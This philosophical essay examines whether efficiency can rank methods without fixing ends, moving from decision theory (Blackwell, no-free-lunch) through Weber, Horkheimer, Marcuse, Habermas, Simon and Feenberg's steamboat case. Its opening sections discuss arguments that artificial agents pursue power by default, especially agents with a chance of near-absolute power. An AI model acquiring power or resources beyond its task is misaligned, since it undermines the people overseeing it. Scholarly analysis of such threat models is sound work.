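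If one menu includes everything on another, the two can be compared without counting options. A person with $20 in cash can buy the same book as a person with a $20 book token, or something else. Tarsney (2025) uses this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to give a partial answer to Gallow and Thorstad. He measures power by the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) can never do worse there. This is another case of dominance, with possible ends in place of criteria.

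Like dominance, it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a company will send an employee to one of four cities. Under the first scheme, she strikes out one city and the company draws lots among the other three. Under the second, she names a favourite, which has a 1/2 chance of being drawn, and the other three have a 1/6 chance each. An employee who would hate one city and be equally happy in the rest should choose the first scheme, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of being sent there. An employee who cares only about one particular city should choose the second, which gives her a 1/2 chance of going there instead of 1/3.

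An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to avoid a disaster, while one that finds most outcomes poor wants the power to get the rare good one. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of two positions an agent is more likely to prefer without information about the agent's ends.

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position would serve it better, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence arguments predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents surrounded by strong rivals.

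### A test that every decision-maker prefers

The clearest ranking of this kind concerns information. Suppose a test for a disease is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, and a clerk then flips one report in five at random. The doctor receives a correct report if the test was right and the clerk left it alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if the test was wrong and the clerk flipped it (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the report is right 74 per cent of the time.

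No doctor has a reason to prefer the clerk's version of the reports, in which one in five is flipped, to the originals. If she has the originals, she can flip one in five herself, so she can achieve anything with them that she could achieve with the clerk's version. This is true whether she is more worried about missing a case or treating a healthy person.

The American statistician David Blackwell proved the harder converse in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and a second paper in 1953. If every expected-utility maximiser finds one test at least as good as another, the second must be a version of the first with random noise added. Kosenko (2021) calls the result "a completely unambiguous ranking", which is true for the pairs it covers.

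Many pairs of tests fall outside it, even when one is more accurate overall. A rival test might catch only 70 per cent of ill patients but never flag a healthy one. If half the patients are ill, it is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the original. But a positive result on the original test leaves a 10 per cent chance that the patient is healthy, so a surgeon who operates only when she is at least 95 per cent sure would never operate on that result alone and should prefer the rival. A doctor who mainly wants to miss fewer cases should prefer the original.

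The ranking also assumes that the doctor knows the error rates, that the clerk's mistakes do not depend on who is ill, and that the better test costs no more. The requirement that she maximise expected utility can be relaxed. *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou 2015) extends the result to many people who dislike not knowing the probabilities, provided that they commit in advance to what they will do after each report.

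Better information may not help someone with a different task. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers people who see how often each report occurs and then choose the option with the best worst case. The original test and the clerk's version tie by its criterion, because anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. If a quarter of a large population is ill, the original test is positive for 30 per cent of people and the clerk's version for 38 per cent. A health ministry can work back to a quarter from either figure, so it should buy the clerk's version if that is cheaper.

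### When knowing does harm

Blackwell's comparison also assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the information exists. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that when this assumption fails, public information can make people worse off. Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks and the other nothing, with equal odds for each. Both dislike risk, so they plan to sign an agreement to share the harvest, which would guarantee each of them 50 sacks. If a free and perfectly accurate public forecast comes out before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Before the forecast, both farmers would prefer that nobody publish it, because it replaces a certain 50 sacks with an even chance of 100 or none.

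Either farmer would still gain from being the only one to see the forecast. He could sign if his own crop was going to fail and refuse if it wasn't, at least until his neighbour realised that he signed only when he expected his crop to fail.

Gallow describes a stranger case, in which an agent that wants only paperclips would give some up to remain ignorant. A perfect predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if he foresaw that it would later hand one back, and none otherwise. The agent always picks the act that would be the best news about its situation. If it doesn't know what the predictor did, it hands one back, since doing so is a sign that it has the 100. If it knows, it hands nothing back either way, and the predictor will have given it nothing because he foresaw this. So it gives up 90 paperclips not to be told, hands one back, and finishes with 9. Here the harm comes from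 the predictor's response to what the agent would do if it knew.

### Looking in boxes

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to conflict with the idea that some means serve almost any end. They concern methods of searching for the best of many options when checking each one takes effort. Averaged over every possible objective, all such methods do equally well with the same number of checks, as long as none checks the same option twice.

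Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes in any order, and may choose the second after seeing what is in the first. Whatever method she uses, she will find at least one prize in exactly six of the eight arrangements, because she fails only when both boxes she opens are empty. A method can do better only if some arrangements are more common than others. If she knows that the first box is usually full, she should open it, but the theorem leaves out such knowledge.

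If the searcher may open all three boxes, she finds a prize in seven of the eight arrangements, and the third look never leaves her worse off. As with the original test report, she can always ignore it and do what she would have done without it. Wolpert and Macready's result is compatible with Blackwell's because Blackwell's theorem compares a body of information with a larger one that includes it, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems compare two ways of using the same number of looks, neither of which includes the other.

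Gallow similarly finds that an agent with random desires, facing a single choice between two actions, is as likely to prefer one as the other. Averaging over all possible ends can favour having more options or more information, but it gives no reason to choose one particular option over another. A finished method for making parts has already turned its hours and electricity into a particular result, so choosing it is more like choosing one option than like gaining more options.

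### What the means cost

Extra options and information are worth having if they are free. Gallow notes that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, yet nobody expects intelligent machines to hoard them. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources.

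Some defenders of convergence reply that a very capable agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that "a cost is something you don't want", so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's ends.

The path with three outcomes shows how quickly a cost can cancel the advantage of having options. Suppose that each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that taking this path costs the traveller *c*, measured in the same units. The probability that she should still take it is

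3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

A toll of 0.25 reduces the probability from 75 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a toll of 0.5 reduces it to about 27 per cent. Someone who knows the toll only in dollars or hours can't use the formula without knowing how much a dollar or an hour matters to the traveller compared with the outcomes.

Tarsney's results imply that if one position extends the available lotteries in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept at least a small risk to reach it. But how much risk it will accept depends on what it wants. Tarsney notes that in a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is usually dangerous and can rule out "a quiet, carefree, private life".

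## Formal rationality and the critique of instrumental reason

Money can serve more ends than most things can, so people can compare methods by their cost in money without asking what anyone will do with the savings. The German sociologist Max Weber studied what makes this kind of calculation possible and what it leaves out. The distinctions he drew in *Economy and Society*, unfinished when he died in 1920, became a starting point for the critique of "instrumental reason", meaning reason that only finds means and treats ends as given or beyond argument.

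### Iron or platinum

In *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*, a chapter of that book, Weber used "technique" about as broadly as Ellul did later. He listed techniques of prayer, lovemaking and war. A technical question, in his sense, is a doubt about which means to an end is most efficient. Anyone who asks one takes the end as given and ignores all other wants.

Suppose an engineer can make a machine part from either iron or platinum, and has enough of both. If he decides on technical grounds alone, he asks only which metal does the job better and which takes less labour and other resources to work. If platinum resists corrosion better and is no harder to shape, he uses platinum. The question becomes economic when he considers how scarce platinum is and what else people could do with it. For Weber, the cost of a means is the other wants that go unsatisfied because somebody used it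 here, so an economic question weighs ends against each other. (Robbins drew almost the same line a decade later with Crusoe's wood.)

A technique can be rational even when nobody wants the product. Weber gave the example of using the most modern methods to manufacture ordinary air. No engineer could object to the procedure, although it would be economically absurd.

This seems to give Ellul a small area in which the most efficient method is determinate. It is small because Weber's engineer still counts labour, and Weber admitted that the cost of labour depends on its usefulness for other ends. If platinum saves an hour of filing but needs a hotter furnace, the engineer has to weigh labour against fuel, as the workshop did, and so has to consider the wants he was supposed to ignore. Weber remarked that technologists consider scarcity even in the chemical laboratory.

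He thought a war economy came closest to having a single clear goal, and that its calculations were therefore mostly technical. But that goal lasts only as long as the war, and he thought such an economy tends towards bankruptcy because the urgency of winning leaves almost no concern for the peace that follows.

### What capital accounting needs

Weber called economic action formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate it in numbers. Its substantive rationality is how well it provides for some group of people, judged by a set of ultimate values. Weber allowed any values to serve as the standard, so an egalitarian, a defender of class privilege and a general who wants a stronger army can judge the same economy differently.

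Money allows the most calculation because it puts everything into one unit. But even correct accounts of profit don't show how well land is used to feed people. Weber cited studies of the countryside around Rome, where extensive farming made a satisfactory profit for everyone involved but was far from the best use of the land for producing food.

Weber defended calculation in money against the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who had proposed planning an economy in physical quantities instead. Weber replied that without money, a mill's managers can work out cloth per loom per hour but have no exact way to compare processes that use different materials. He thought this difficulty was permanent, but added that it did not refute anyone's ethical reasons for wanting socialism, since no science could do that.

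Capital accounting is the most exact form of money calculation. A firm values its assets at the start and end of a period and counts the difference as profit or loss. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1947), the English translation of this part of the book, lists eight conditions for this accounting to be fully precise. Owners must hold all the equipment and be free to choose the managers. Nobody may own a job or a worker. No authority may fix prices, output or the terms of contracts. Machinery, officials, courts and the currency must all be predictable. The firm's money must stay separate from the family's.

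Each of these removes something that would make a forecast unreliable. If a weaver has a hereditary right to his loom, the owner cannot plan on replacing him with a faster weaver.

Weber thought slavery suited the accountant less well than hired labor, even though an owner controls a slave more completely than an employee. Slaves tie up capital, their prices swing widely, political changes can wipe out the investment, and the owner can't dismiss them when business is slack. He may also have to feed their children. Hired workers bear the whole cost of bringing up their own children, and largely for this reason the risk of dismissal makes them work harder.

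Weber listed this among the advantages of wage labour for profitability and efficiency. But children eat as much under either system. Unless wages rise to match, hiring moves the cost of raising the next generation outside the firm's system boundary, just as the workshop's smoke fell outside its accounts. Matching people to the work they are good at is different, because it saves effort whoever keeps the books. (The main reason for rejecting slavery is that it wrongs the slave, and that doesn't appear in the accounts either.)

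Weber concluded that the requirements of formal and substantive rationality are "always in principle in conflict", however often they agree in practice. He conceded that they had agreed fairly well in the decades before he wrote, if the standard was providing a minimum subsistence for as many people as possible. "In conflict" therefore seems too strong. He does show that we can learn little from an economy's exact calculations about how well it meets people's wants unless we also know who has the income to pay.

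### Who judges the ends?

Weber left the choice of ultimate values to the people who hold them. The philosopher Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt School of Marx-influenced German social theorists, thought this was a disaster. In his 1941 essay *End of Reason*, written in exile from Nazi Germany, he described what people still meant by reason as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends", which is as useful in war as in business.

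Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, called reasoning about the means to given ends subjective reason. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists had also believed in objective reason, which could discover what people ought to aim at. Someone who accepts only subjective reason can rationally compare two aims as means to a third, but cannot rationally assess an aim that serves no further one. Horkheimer concluded that modern thinkers had left the choice of ends to "the conflicting interests to which our world actually seems abandoned".

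Horkheimer applied this argument to democracy. In the age of free markets, many people valued human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups later found a dictatorship more useful, no objection founded on reason could stop them. They would be foolish not to try if they had a real chance of success. The statement that dictatorship is bad would be valid only for people who don't benefit from it. In a footnote, he added that Weber's substantive rationality was no help, because it gives no way to tell a better ultimate value from a worse one.

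Part of this is hard to dispute. The workshop needed a rate of exchange between hours and kilowatt-hours before it could rank its methods. If there is no reason to prefer one rate over another, whoever has the power to set the rate will do so, or everyone will keep using last year's rate.

The conclusion about dictatorship is premature. People who recommend a dictatorship usually promise order, prosperity or an end to corruption, and those promises can be false. Weber himself thought that people could use science to work out the results of a proposal, including the unwanted ones that its supporters would have to accept. Arguments of this kind can refute many defenders of dictatorship, but they fail against a man who wants power for himself, knows how it will harm everyone else and doesn't care.

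Horkheimer needed objective reason to answer that man. But he mainly showed what we lose by giving it up, and a belief can be comforting or politically useful without being true. He even remarked that the old concepts of the greatest good had come to sound mythological. Anyone who wants to revive them has to explain how two people who disagree about the greatest good could find out who is right.

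### The dial in the manager's office

Horkheimer worried that thought had become a tool for any purpose, good or bad. His colleague Herbert Marcuse denied that machines were neutral tools. In his 1964 essay "Industrialization and Capitalism in the Work of Max Weber", he examined Weber's conditions for capital accounting, which include private owners and disciplined workers. He argued that calculation is not merely formal if it depends on one particular kind of domination. He made the same claim about machinery, arguing that purposes of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus", not only how it is used.

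Suppose a factory can buy either of two packing lines. They cost the same, use the same electricity and pack 6,000 boxes a shift with the same number of people, so they are equally efficient by any measure of boxes, hours or kilowatt-hours. The manager controls the speed of one line with a dial, while the workers control the speed of the other with a lever. The dial would let the manager raise the speed without asking anyone. It would also let him predict output more exactly, which Weber's accountant would welcome, though the workers might well prefer the lever.

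Marcuse was right that a decision about power can be part of a machine's design, and that a demand for calculability can favour such a decision. In *Marxism and the Critique of Social Rationality*, Feenberg quotes an early admission of the motive. Andrew Ure, who wrote in praise of the factory system in 1835, complained that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tended to become. It doesn't follow that every machine serves such a purpose, since a pump, for example, may have no dial whose setting anyone would dispute.

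*One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964) argues more broadly that advanced industrial society looks like the embodiment of reason but is "irrational as a whole". In Marcuse's view, its productivity prevents people from developing freely, and it keeps the peace by constantly threatening war. Two countries can each build missiles without waste and both become less safe, so efficient parts need not make a sensible whole. But Marcuse had to judge the whole by ends such as safety and free development to call it irrational. This is a substantive judgment in Weber's sense, and it needs its own defence.

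Marcuse went furthest when he suggested that a society without domination would have a different science, which would establish "essentially different facts". The two packing lines don't support this, since the same laws of electricity govern both motors. Feenberg argues in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology* that Marcuse makes a strong point about the social setting of science and technology when he calls science political and technology ideological, but that he blurs the difference between science and politics.

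### Habermas's reply

Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the school, answered in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", which he wrote for Marcuse's seventieth birthday in 1968. He argued that technology is not the project of one class or period that another could replace. Human beings have to work to survive, and they have built devices to take over the functions of their bodies, first those of the hands and legs, then of the senses, and finally of the brain. As long as we have such bodies and live by work, he thought, we cannot exchange our technology for one of a completely different kind. According to *The Problem of Technics in Habermas*, this argument ties science and technology to a purposive rationality embedded in the development of the species.

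Habermas distinguished work, in which people follow technical rules and fail if they have the facts wrong, from interaction, in which they follow norms that they can justify to each other. Breaking a norm is a different kind of mistake from building a weak bridge. He thought the problem was the spread of technical thinking into interaction. When governments take on the job of keeping the economy stable, officials present political decisions as technical problems for experts to solve, which leaves citizens with nothing to discuss.

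Suppose a health department closes a small hospital because each bed there costs more than at a large one 40 miles away. The cost per bed is a technical matter, and the residents can be wrong about it. Habermas distinguishes such matters from questions like how far a sick person should have to travel to save the department money. A cost table can hide that question, and he would want the residents to argue about it in public.

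Habermas's defence of technology is weaker. Everyone has an interest in controlling nature well enough to keep warm, but that interest doesn't settle the choice between a boiler, a heat pump and a thick jumper, or between the dial and the lever. The general interest of the species is a reason to have some technology, and the laws of nature limit which designs will work, but Marcuse's narrower claim was about the designs that remain within those limits. Habermas could reply that the position of the speed control is a question about interaction, which the factory should settle by discussion. But then questions about interaction arise within work, and leaving the machinery to engineers can't keep the two separate.

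This is roughly the complaint in Feenberg's *The Rational Critique of Rationality*. Habermas and his followers seem to believe that experts can settle technical questions properly as long as they stay out of the rest of life, whereas Feenberg treats design itself as open to politics. In 1976, Agger objected that Marcuse was closer to Marx and that Habermas's position led only to reform. These points may matter to a Marxist, but they don't show that a different physics is possible.

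Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, argues that Habermas criticised Marcuse's theory in order to rescue it, and that this criticism led to early versions of Habermas's later theory of communication. Both men wanted people to be able to question the ends that technicians serve, but they disagreed about whether that also required questioning the technology itself.

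### Rifles, bears and fire stations

American scholars of public administration made a plainer version of this argument in the 1940s. In 1937 the administrator Luther Gulick had called efficiency "axiom number one in the value scale of administration". He considered citizen boards and small local governments highly inefficient, though he accepted that a democracy might need them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in "The Science of Public Administration" (1947) that efficiency is one value among several, and that writers like Gulick had not shown why it should come first. He pointed out that even Belsen and Dachau were efficient by one scale of values.

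Gulick's boards are inefficient only if residents' participation counts as an obstacle to the result. Gulick left participation out of the output and counted the time it took as waste. But if the town wants its residents to have a say, a board provides some of what the town wants, and an office that decides faster without them provides less.

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, also from 1947, avoids this mistake by separating the factual and value elements of decisions. Under his criterion of efficiency, an administrator chooses the alternative that gives "the largest result for the given application of resources", but the criterion leaves open what should count as a result. Simon thought elected bodies should supply the values and administrators should work out which alternative serves them best. When critics complained that efficiency was ruthless, he answered that the fault lay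 in counting too few values, since damage to anything people care about belongs in the calculation.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks efficiency must be heartless, but it leaves the administrator with a lot to find out from the legislature. Suppose a law requires a fire department to protect the public, and the department can afford one new station. A station near the warehouses would prevent $2 million of damage a year and save one life. A station near the old housing would prevent $500,000 of damage and save three lives. If the department picks the warehouses, it gives up two lives to prevent another $1.5 million of damage, which treats a life as worth less than $750,000. The law doesn't specify how to weigh lives against property, so the fire chief has to choose a weight himself or ask the legislature.

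Simon knew that administrators routinely make value judgments. He wanted them to answer to elected bodies for the values they used, so they would have to state those values. His division of labour therefore describes who should be accountable better than it describes how decisions are actually divided.

Dwight Waldo attacked the preoccupation with efficiency in *The Administrative State* (1948). Things are efficient or inefficient for given purposes, he wrote, and what serves one purpose may defeat another. A large-bore rifle is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear, but the meal is better for keeping the bear alive. Waldo accepted that efficiency could be objective and useful within a framework of consciously held values. He thought the concept worked best for routine tasks, such as typing, and became less helpful as the purposes became more important.

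Simon could agree with nearly all of this, including the bear example, since his criterion also presupposes a purpose. He and Waldo fell out badly in 1952, when Waldo criticised the separation of facts from values and Simon accused him of writing in a loose, literary style. They differed over whether a criterion that depends on someone else to supply the values should be central to public administration. Simon's criterion can identify waste, such as a department sending two crews where one would do, but an official who says "efficient" without saying for what can use it to avoid a harder conversation about purposes.

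### Burning down the house to roast a pig

Gulick, Dahl, Simon and Waldo all wrote as if someone first chooses the ends and someone then looks for the means. Simon had doubts about this even in *Administrative Behavior*, where he noted that people often state their ends incompletely because they haven't considered what else they could achieve, and that in practice nobody can fully separate means from ends.

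Horkheimer accused pragmatists of turning reason into an instrument for purposes that came from outside it. The American philosopher John Dewey, then the best-known living pragmatist, had already denied that ends come from outside reason. His *Theory of Valuation* (1939) describes an "end-in-view" as a plan that guides what someone does next. Like any plan, it can turn out badly, and a sensible person revises it after learning what it requires and what else it leads to.

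Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the invention of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the roasted animals, lick their fingers and like the taste. So they build more houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if an end had a value quite apart from the means of reaching it.

The story proves less than he wanted. Weber could say that the family also wants somewhere to live, and that they lose a house to get their dinner. They weigh the two ends badly, but neither end has changed.

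Simon gave a better example later, in the 1981 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he discussed design without final goals. A painter puts some colour on a canvas, and the pattern suggests a new aim, which guides the next patch of paint and may change once she sees the result. Nobody could have ranked her brushstrokes by how well they served the finished picture before she knew what it would be. Simon saw something similar in the rebuilding of Pittsburgh, where the planners' initial success in the city centre showed people what was possible and led to projects that had not been part of the original goal.

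Horkheimer thought that subjective reason gave people no way to reason about a new end that served no higher end. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson answered that people often begin with a vague end and make it more specific by adding what, where, when or for whom.

A hospital may want to care well for dying patients, for example. It could specify this as keeping them alive for as long as possible, or as letting them spend their last weeks at home without pain. Time at home would be part of good care itself, whereas a van that delivers nurses is only a means to it. The staff can still give reasons for preferring one specification. Richardson's standard is coherence, or how well a specification fits with their respect for patients' wishes and the other things they value.

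Which method is more efficient depends on what the hospital chooses to count. A ventilator may do better if it counts days of life per dollar, while a visiting nurse will probably do better if it counts painless days at home. The staff couldn't compare the two without choosing a measure, although they may have chosen it only after looking at last year's figures. A choice of ends is therefore prior to a ranking of methods in the sense that the ranking depends on it. It doesn't have to come earlier in time, and the staff can make it again next year.

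In "The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard" (2000), Richardson used this account to criticise cost-benefit analysis. The standard adds up people's existing preferences, so it gives them no way to reconsider those preferences when they learn something new. An economist can reply that she is willing to repeat the study after people change their minds. This reply is fair as long as people are given a chance to reconsider before the department acts on the first study.

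A ruthless man's ends may be coherent, so Richardson's method won't necessarily persuade the would-be dictator whom Horkheimer feared. But it does show that ordinary disputes about ends need not be decided immediately by power or habit, because people who share a vague end can argue about what it amounts to.

### Ends cut to fit the means

People may also change their ends to find a use for equipment they already have. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He had large technical organisations in mind. These may control the markets they sell to, influence the politicians who regulate them, look for a mission that suits what they can already do, stimulate the needs they serve, or find a crisis that justifies their expansion. Speed, precise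 measurement and efficiency itself can then become ends, even in parts of life where they once seemed out of place.

Winner's idea explains why Ellul's thesis can look true. If people narrow an end until it fits the method they already have, that method will be the most efficient, and nobody will remember having chosen the method.

But Dewey and Winner both describe people who change an end after looking at the means, and from outside the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a hospital chose time at home as its aim, but it has plenty of intensive-care beds and few nurses who can travel. A year later the board announces that good care means longer survival, and starts to report days of life per dollar. The board may have learnt that patients were frightened at home and asked to come back. That would be a discovery about what good care is for these patients, and it would still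 matter if visiting nurses were free. If the board learnt only that expensive beds were standing empty, it learnt about its means and changed its end to suit them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster suggested a similar test for individuals, which is to give people back the option they had lost and see whether they want it again. Someone who has tried both city and country life and come to prefer the city will usually still prefer it when he could move back, whereas someone who stopped wanting what he couldn't have is likely to start wanting it again. In the hospital's case, a donor could offer to pay for the nurses. If the board then returns at once to its old aim, it had probably scaled that aim back to fit its means.

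The test isn't conclusive. Habit can keep a reduced end in place after the shortage is over, especially if the staff who remember the old one have left. It also helps to ask patients and families who have seen both kinds of care, and to find out who proposed the change and whose budget grew as a result. A ventilator manufacturer could be right about dying patients, but its claims are weak evidence because it profits from selling ventilators.

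The board might also have decided that most patients would be better off at home but that it couldn't afford this. In that case it has changed its plan but not its end. It can report its days of life per dollar alongside the number of patients who asked to go home and had to stay. If it leaves out the second figure, readers can't tell that the hospital gave anything up.

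## Feenberg on how social values enter technical design

Winner described people who change their ends to suit their existing equipment. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who wrote his doctorate under Marcuse, studied how people build their values into equipment and later mistake the result for plain engineering. He wanted to know whether workers could run modern industry democratically. The usual objection was that efficient machinery can't be run without bosses, so he tried to show that engineering alone doesn't explain why machinery came to suit bosses.

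In *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), Feenberg begins with underdetermination, the thesis that technical principles alone usually leave several workable designs open, so somebody has to choose among them on other grounds. He adds that people often redefine the problem while they are solving it. Ellul could answer that the other grounds are efficiency, but a ranking of solutions to the old problem may be useless for the new one.

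Feenberg's examples include the early bicycle and the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone company designed for its subscribers. The company wanted to give people access to databases. It made the terminal look like part of the household telephone because it feared they would reject anything resembling office equipment. Some users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to each other on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat. Suppose one version of the network finds a train time in two seconds but takes ten to deliver a message, while another takes five seconds for either. The first is better for looking up trains and the second for chatting. An engineer could have ranked the two versions correctly before or after users turned to chat, but the rankings would differ.

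A group demands something, such as safety, and gets it through the market, a strike or a law. Engineers translate the demand into measurements, such as the thickness of a boiler wall. New engineers then learn these measurements as part of what a boiler is, and tend to lose sight of the reasons behind them. Feenberg calls a social demand in this form a technical code. People still calculate efficiency, but they compare only designs that comply with the code.

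In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of one of Feenberg's later books considers the objection that physics and the available materials settle the best design once someone has fully stated the purpose. The reviewer replies that this concedes Feenberg's point, because a full statement of the purpose has to include social facts. For example, clothes should protect people from the weather, but a Victorian who rode home to a cold house needed more protection than someone who walks from a heated flat to a heated car.

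### Fair exams and narrow pavements

Feenberg uses the term "formal bias" for the way a fair-looking design or procedure can favour one group, even if nobody intends it, because of its structure or the context it operates in. Suppose a firm promotes whoever does best in an exam. Everyone answers the same questions and the examiners don't see the names, but the exam is on Saturday evening, when people with small children find it hard to come.

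In *Technical politics*, a study of Feenberg's work, Kirkpatrick (2020) explains that Feenberg distinguishes constitutive and implementation bias from substantive bias, which comes from prejudice, as in a law that forbids women to own property. Constitutive bias is part of the design itself, as when a pavement is too narrow for a wheelchair. Implementation bias comes from the setting, as when a firm holds an exam at a time that disadvantages some candidates. The firm could remove this bias by rescheduling the exam.

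Feenberg was most concerned with bias in favour of managers. He used "operational autonomy" to mean their freedom to make decisions without answering to the workers and neighbours who have to live with the results. He argued that managers tend to choose technology that preserves this freedom, and can do so while thinking only about efficiency.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make on an assembly line, which sets everyone's pace. Small teams could make it for $18, plus the cost of checking that their members are working. A conventional firm, whose workers gain nothing from higher output, spends $5 on checking, so the line is cheaper by $3. A cooperative whose members share the profits spends only $1, so teams are cheaper by $1. Both firms have calculated correctly and used money as their measure.

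Feenberg similarly argues that real assembly lines count as progress in firms that have to impose discipline from above, but would not in an economy of cooperatives whose members disciplined themselves. Whether cooperatives would need so little checking is an empirical question. Clark thought that nineteenth-century workers needed employers to make them work harder. If he was right, the cooperative might also have to spend close to $5.

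### Children in the mills

In 1844 the British Parliament debated limits on working hours in textile factories. One member called regulation "a false principle of humanity, which in the end is certain to defeat itself" and said the argument for regulation was in principle an argument for abolishing factory labour. Factory owners and economists also claimed that industry needed children and long days.

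Feenberg points out that the limits did not ruin industry. Employers got more work out of each hour, while children went to school and entered the factories later, with more skill and discipline. Machine designers came to assume that workers would be prepared in this way. Nobody now regards keeping eight-year-olds out of factories as a cost that a manager could save.

The change was slower than this account suggests. An Act of 1833 had already barred children under nine from most textile mills. The 1844 Act lowered the minimum age to eight, but it limited younger children to about half a day's work and required them to spend part of the day at school. Mills continued to use children under this half-time system for about another 75 years, until after the First World War.

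The law may also have been only part of the cause. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in textiles was declining before 1833, because families were earning more and new machinery reduced the need for children. In his view, the Acts sped up the decline. If so, technology also influenced the values, since it was easier to protect children once employers had less use for them.

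The member of Parliament was still wrong about what would happen to industry, but industry's survival doesn't show that the limits cost it nothing. In *Capital*, Marx cites the manufacturer Gardner, who cut the working day at his two Preston mills from 12 hours to 11 in 1844. A year later he was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before. Output per hour had risen by about 9 per cent. Marx thought that people were working more intensely. If so, the shorter day may not have been more efficient by Marglin's test, which counts effort as an input.

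Some families also lost a child's wages in the 1840s and did not share in the later benefits of a better-educated workforce. Feenberg's favourable verdict depends partly on his looking back from a century and a half later.

### Bursting boilers

Feenberg's other main case is the American steamboat. Boiler explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between the first proposal for federal regulation in 1816 and 1852, when Feenberg says regulation took effect. Passengers kept travelling in growing numbers, which shipowners took to mean that passengers were satisfied. Politicians, however, won votes by demanding safer boats. After Congress required technical improvements, accidents fell sharply. Feenberg infers that technology alone had not determined the safe design, since otherwise a law would have been unnecessary. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually issued uniform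 codes that defined a proper boiler.

Feenberg relied on the historian John Burke, who in 1966 described how an unregulated industry had failed and the government had gradually learned to control it. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) checked this account against new estimates of traffic on the western rivers. The table below averages their yearly rates.

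| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 43 | 303 |
| 1833–40 | 19 | 218 |
| 1841–48 | 10 | 79 |
| 1849–52 | 7 | 110 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of explosions had fallen by more than four-fifths before the 1852 Act came into force. One reason was that mechanics kept making small improvements. On early steamboats, for instance, the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boilers. When a boat stopped at a dock, the pump stopped too, but the fires kept burning and the water could fall dangerously low. A separate pump, known as the "doctor", solved this problem, and many boats had one by 1852.

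Better knowledge may have helped too. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to experiment on boilers. The researchers disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. But they didn't measure the effect of the research, and few people on the rivers knew of the institute's report for its first ten years.

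Earlier laws had achieved little. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and other states followed, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within its own state. The federal Act of 1838, which Feenberg does not mention, gave inspectors no criteria and made their income depend on a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Langlois and colleagues found that the Act had no measurable effect on explosions.

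The 1852 Act was much stricter. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, explosions per mile would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and about 1.7 times the actual rate in 1860. They had only eight years of data after the Act and couldn't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time, but the law probably made boilers safer.

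Feenberg is therefore right that political pressure changed the boiler. But he gives the law too much credit, since owners and mechanics had made much progress without an effective law. Not all owners opposed regulation, and those in the west wanted a new inspection system, partly so that the government would pay for it.

Whether the unregulated industry was failing also depends on what one counts. From 1841–44 to 1849–52, traffic on the western rivers doubled and deaths from explosions rose from about 250 to about 770. The risk per mile, which a passenger deciding whether to board a boat needed to know, was far lower than in the 1820s, but a congressman could reasonably care more about the total number of deaths.

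### Does a settled standard cost anything?

Feenberg argues that once a standard is settled, people stop counting the expense of meeting it as a cost. A shipowner's accounts don't list the thickness of the boiler wall as a safety expense, and a builder who makes the wall thinner to save money is committing a crime. He concludes that raising a standard changes the definition of the object rather than trading one good for another.

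Feenberg is right about the accounts, but a thicker wall still takes more iron, and that iron, like Crusoe's wood, has other uses. The cost also becomes visible again whenever somebody proposes changing the standard. If a new alloy made thinner walls just as safe, engineers would soon calculate how much the old rule was wasting.

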